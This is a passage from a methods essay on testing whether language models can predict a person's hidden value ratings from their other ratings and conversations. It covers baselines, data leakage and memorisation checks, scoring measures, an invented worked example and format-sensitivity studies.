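An AI can also infer a hidden value from a neighbouring one, especially where the newer theory splits one value into two. In a second, harder round, the tester therefore hides a whole broad group of values, as in the example of Anna's missing quarter.

The test should give the model raw ratings, because the standard scoring method centers ratings on the full profile, which reveals the hidden score. *AI and My Values* subtracted each person's average over all 57 answers, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh also normalised each profile across all 19 values. This was harmless in those studies because neither asked a model to work out one score from the others. Anyone reusing such data for this test needs the original ratings, and should center them only on the values shown to the model.

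The researcher should also remove statements of the tested value from the conversation. For example, if Anna says "I need excitement in my life", the researcher should delete that sentence before testing whether the AI can predict how much she values stimulation. A mention of her motorcycle can stay, because inferring her values from such details is part of the task.

### Keeping the answers out of the model

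Any rule with adjustable numbers will look better than it is if researchers test it on the people they used to set those numbers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) scored how closely simulated answers resembled those of 263 Lithuanian employees, with a maximum score of 1. A statistical model that reproduces answer frequencies and correlations scored .927 when they fitted it to all 263 people, but .824 when they fitted it only to the 163 people outside their main test group.

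Researchers should split participants at random into a fitting group and a test group. They should also keep some whole countries out of the fitting group, since a rule that works in one country can fail in another.

A language model may also have seen the survey records during training. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers that tested language models on public data tables and found that none had checked whether the models had already seen the data, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables word for word. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) found that models were more familiar with prominent official surveys than with a small one run by trade organisations. The European Social Survey is a risky choice because it is also prominent.

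Researchers can check whether a model has memorised records. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) describes two quick tests. In one, the model must name a table's columns from a few sample rows, and in the other, it must reproduce the table's first lines. GPT-4o succeeded at both tasks on a public table of heart patients. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) uses multiple-choice quizzes built from real rows and altered copies, and compares the model's answers with those of simpler methods.

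A model may have seen a table even if it can't recite it. The safest option is to collect new answers after the model's training has ended and keep them private until the test is over. The model may still know from published research that people who value tradition also tend to value conformity. That is legitimate general knowledge, and the baselines allow for it.

### The rules a model has to beat

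The baselines run roughly from the least informed to the most informed:

1. **Population mean.** Everybody gets the average score for the hidden value.
2. **Country mean.** Everybody gets their country's average.
3. **Demographics.** A formula fitted to other people uses age, sex, education and similar facts.
4. **Average visible rating.** The rule uses only how highly the person rates values in general.
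5. **Cosine rule.** The rule fits a curve to the person's visible values and reads off the hidden one.
6. **Regression on the visible values.** The prediction is a weighted sum of the visible scores, with weights that worked best in the fitting group.
7. **Most similar respondents.** The rule averages the hidden-value scores of the person's closest matches in the fitting group.

The gain in accuracy from the fourth rule to the fifth measures what the circle adds. Regression can predict better still because it doesn't assume a smooth curve. If dependability behaves differently from caring in some country, the weights will reflect that. Predicting from the most similar respondents can also capture combinations that a weighted sum misses, but it requires a large fitting group. Either of these last two rules may be the best.

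Ku and colleagues' results show why a model should be compared with every baseline on the list. Always giving the most common answer was right 46.6 percent of the time, and a formula using demographics was right 47.0 percent of the time. The best language model did better, at 52.1 percent, but a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, reached 58.3 percent from the same respondents' visible answers. The random forest had the advantage of training on about 960 other respondents. The language models had no such examples, though their instructions included the overall frequency of each answer.

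Even the simplest baselines can be hard to beat. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 models that return a probability for each possible answer. All 14 predicted individuals' answers less well than the answer frequencies of other respondents did, by between 6 and 55 percent. But the models were given only 11 facts about each employee, such as age and position, and a regression on the same facts beat the frequencies by only 1 percent.

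The population baseline should be a fixed average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* used a random draw from the population's scores as its main baseline, which is much easier to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, the average error from guessing with a random draw is 41 percent larger than from guessing the mean.

Two further steps make the comparison fairer to the model. Researchers should let it answer with decimals such as 3.7, because restricting it to whole numbers exaggerates uncertain predictions. They should also use the fitting group to correct any tendency to predict scores that are too high, too low or too extreme. Regression already uses that group to estimate the usual scores, so without this correction the model could do worse than regression merely because it lacks information about how people tend to use the questionnaire.

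### Choosing the measures

**Error** is the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores. Researchers can divide the AI's error by the error from guessing the population mean for everyone. A result of 0.80 then means the AI's error is a fifth lower.

**Correlation across people** shows, for one value at a time, whether the model can tell who cares more about it.

**Correlation within a profile** is the easiest of the three to misread, because an AI can get a high correlation by predicting the same typical profile for everyone. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared average ratings in 13 countries and found that each country's profile correlated .92 on average with the mean profile of the others. Individual profiles vary more than these national averages.

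Psychologists face the same problem when they study how well people judge each other's personalities. In *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, familiarity with people in general accounted for much of mothers' and friends' apparent insight. Mothers' descriptions correlated .47 with their children's own personality profiles, but only .29 after the researchers removed what the average profile explained. For friends, the correlation fell from .41 to .23.

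The remedy is to subtract each value's average actual score from the actual scores, and its average prediction from the predictions. In *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015) prove that once every trait and every person has the same mean and spread, the average correlation within profiles exactly equals the average correlation across people. A large gap between the two in uncorrected data is therefore a sign that the average profile, or differences in spread, are affecting these averages.

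Correlations within profiles can also mislead when researchers hide one value at a time and then combine the predictions. Suppose a rule predicts each hidden score as the average of the visible ones, and Anna's scores are 5.2, 4.6, 3.8 and 5.6. The rule predicts 4.5 when the 5.6 is hidden and 5.1 when the 3.8 is hidden. The higher the hidden score, the lower the prediction, so the correlation within her profile is exactly −1, even though the same rule predicts differences between people quite well. Researchers can avoid this by hiding several values in the same round and calculating the correlation across only those values.

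### Scoring people who don't fit the circle

The decisive comparison uses people whose scores depart from the circle. Suppose the cosine rule predicts that Anna will rate stimulation 3, but she rates it 5 in both surveys. A model that only applies the circle will also predict about 3. If another model predicts 4.5 because of something in her conversation, it is using information about Anna that the circle doesn't capture.

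An average over everyone can hide this difference, because most people are close to typical. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, GPT-4 read people's social media posts and predicted their openness to experience with an average error of 0.50 points on a five-point scale. The error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people who scored highest and 1.1 for the quarter who scored lowest. The average error was low largely because GPT-4 predicted high openness for nearly everyone.

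If researchers select unusual people by how far their hidden answers differ from the cosine prediction, they will also pick people who simply ticked the wrong box. No predictor could foresee those mistakes, so scoring on the same answers would make every method look worse than it is. Researchers can avoid this by using the first survey's hidden answers to identify people who depart from the circle, and the second survey's answers to score the predictions. People rarely make the same mistake twice, so most of the departures that remain in the second survey are real.

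Poole and Jahanbakhsh picked their 152 profiles, eight for each value, to differ as much as possible from one another, but an unusual profile can still fit the circle. For example, someone who cares intensely about power and hardly at all about other people's welfare is rare but fits the circle perfectly.

Researchers can also use everyone's data for this comparison. They subtract the cosine prediction from both the model's prediction and the person's actual score in the second survey, then correlate the two differences. If a model merely reproduces the cosine rule, the first difference is zero for everyone. A positive correlation means that when the model's prediction differs from the cosine prediction, it tends to differ in the right direction.

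### Comparing spread and regularity

Accuracy scores don't measure whether the predicted profiles as a whole look like real ones. The simplest check is to compare their spread by dividing the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the actual scores. Ku and colleagues found ratios of .67 to .85 for language models and .72 for the random forest, and argue that the models with higher ratios preserved more of the variety in people's opinions. But those models were right less often than the random forest, so some of the extra variety was probably error. The best ratio equals the correlation between predictions and actual scores, so .85 is too high for a model whose predictions correlate .60 with those scores.

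The second check compares the regularity of each person's predicted and real profiles, measured by how closely each follows a cosine curve. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found excessive regularity in language models' answers to a different kind of questionnaire, about work. Answers to different questions correlated .22 on average among 263 employees, but .36 in the typical model's simulated sample. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews other studies with similar results, including one in which models answered "too consistently".

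Even good predictions are smoother than real answers, so a fair test compares the model's profiles with the regression's predictions as well as with the real profiles. If the model's profiles are much smoother than both, it is probably filling gaps with the textbook circle.

A clear circle in the predictions is not evidence that they are accurate. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), language models instructed to hold particular values produced simulated populations with the expected circle and with correlations between values close to those found in people.

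### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers survey 3,000 people in six countries. They fit the predictor on 1,500 people from five of the countries, test it on another 1,000 from the same countries, and keep the 500 people from the sixth country for a separate test. They hide stimulation, whose scores in the second survey have a variance of 1.00. People's own scores correlate .80 between the two surveys, so the highest correlation any predictor can reach is about .89.

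The last column covers the 200 test participants whose first-survey scores were furthest from the cosine prediction.

| Prediction method | Average squared miss, all 1,000 people | Correlation across people | Average squared miss, 200 people furthest from the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 1.00 | None | 1.68 |
| Country mean | 0.96 | .20 | 1.64 |
| Demographics | 0.91 | .30 | 1.59 |
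| Average visible rating | 0.80 | .45 | 1.48 |
| Cosine rule | 0.64 | .60 | 1.32 |
| Regression on visible values | 0.58 | .65 | 1.08 |
| Most similar respondents | 0.60 | .63 | 1.17 |
| Model, ratings only | 0.63 | .61 | 1.27 |
| Model, ratings and conversation | 0.48 | .72 | 0.76 |

Given only a person's ratings, the model predicts barely better than the cosine rule and worse than regression. Its departures from the cosine prediction correlate only .14 with people's actual departures, so this test gives no evidence that it extrapolates values beyond what the circle already predicts.

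With the conversation, the model now beats every baseline. Its lead over regression is 0.32 among the people furthest from the circle, compared with 0.10 among everyone. With 200 people in the furthest group, chance would typically shift the difference by only about 0.05. The model's departures from the cosine prediction now correlate .50 with the actual departures.

As a control, the researchers then give the model each person's own ratings with somebody else's conversation. Its average squared error rises from 0.48 to 0.70, so the improvement came from what each person said, not from the longer instructions or the extra text. In the sixth country, the model's error is 0.52 and the regression's is 0.66, so the model's advantage isn't limited to the countries used for fitting.

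The model can extrapolate how much someone values stimulation from a conversation combined with ratings, but it has not shown that it can do so from ratings alone. The practical gain is modest, since the model would rank two people correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for regression and 85 percent for a perfect predictor. The researchers would also have to repeat the test for the other 18 values, and should name their main comparison in advance so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards.

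Other results would lead to other verdicts:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The model beats the population mean but not the average visible rating | It may have detected only how generously people rate |
| Correlations are high within profiles but near zero across people | It predicts the typical ranking of values |
| It matches the cosine rule and does no better on people far from the circle | It applies the circle |
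| It matches regression in both groups | It captures how values go together in real surveys, but adds nothing to a simple formula |
| It beats regression in both groups, but not with somebody else's conversation | It has learned something about the person |
| It beats regression on published surveys but not on new ones | It may have memorised the records |
| Its correlation is clearly above the ceiling | The hidden answers have probably leaked |

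### Ranking statements instead of rating them

Some methods have people and models rank values under the same rules. In a Q-sort, a person places statements in columns from least to most important, and each column holds a fixed number of statements. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people from 22 countries sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, with eight statements in each end column and 28 in the middle one. The statements were written to cover Schwartz's 19 values. Twelve language models ranked the same statements, and software used their rankings to place the statements in the same columns.

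The people's sorts fell into three broad viewpoints. The models' average rankings correlated weakly with the closest viewpoint, typically at .14 and at most at .33. Similarity was also low on the main measure, which compares maps of the statements. That result is hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues built each model's map from the differences between its repeated sorts, whereas the human map reflects differences between viewpoints. Two models that gave the same sort every time therefore had no map to compare.

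Models that sorted the values consistently did not necessarily produce maps similar to the human one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated sorts were almost identical (a correlation of .997), but its map barely resembled the human map (.07). GPT-5.1 produced the most similar map (.37), even though its sorts agreed much less with each other (.47). Rewording the instructions also changed GPT-5.1's average ranking so much that the two rankings correlated only .10 at one setting and .30 at another.

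Zheng and colleagues studied the models' own rankings, but researchers could adapt the method to predict how one person sorts the statements. Because everyone fills the same columns, the average visible rating is no longer useful. But if a researcher hides eight statements about stimulation and shows where the other 132 went, the empty places reveal the eight hidden scores, though not which statement has which score. The researcher can prevent this by showing only the order of the visible statements, without their columns.

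### Asking the same question in different ways

A model's apparent values can also change with the format of the question. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 35 model configurations 5,144 situations, such as everyday dilemmas and social problems. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses, and wrote their own answers. The researchers worked out how the ten values ranked under each format.

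| Formats compared | Typical correlation between the two value rankings |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | .73 |
| Choices and written answers | .50 |
| Ratings and written answers | .43 |
| PVQ and written answers | .04 |

The figures come from the 14 to 17 configurations with enough usable answers for each comparison. One model, GLM-4.7, put stimulation first in its ratings, self-direction first in its choices and security first in its written answers. The order of the options also affected choices in all 18 configurations that had enough data to test this.

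The correlations for written answers are weak partly because text is hard to label. Chetvergov and colleagues tried five labelling methods, which often gave the same answer different labels. The PVQ also covers general goals, while the other formats involve particular situations. But *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method, comparing models' PVQ profiles with the replies they were likely to give to real users' questions.

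These studies measured the models' own values, and predictions about a person could be steadier because the model has evidence about that person. To test this, researchers can have the model predict Anna's rating of stimulation, then whether she would choose an adventurous holiday over a safe one, while varying the order of the options and the wording of the instructions. Anna has to answer both questions too. If the model's predictions change with the wording while her answers stay the same, its success in one format is weak evidence that it would predict her values well in another.
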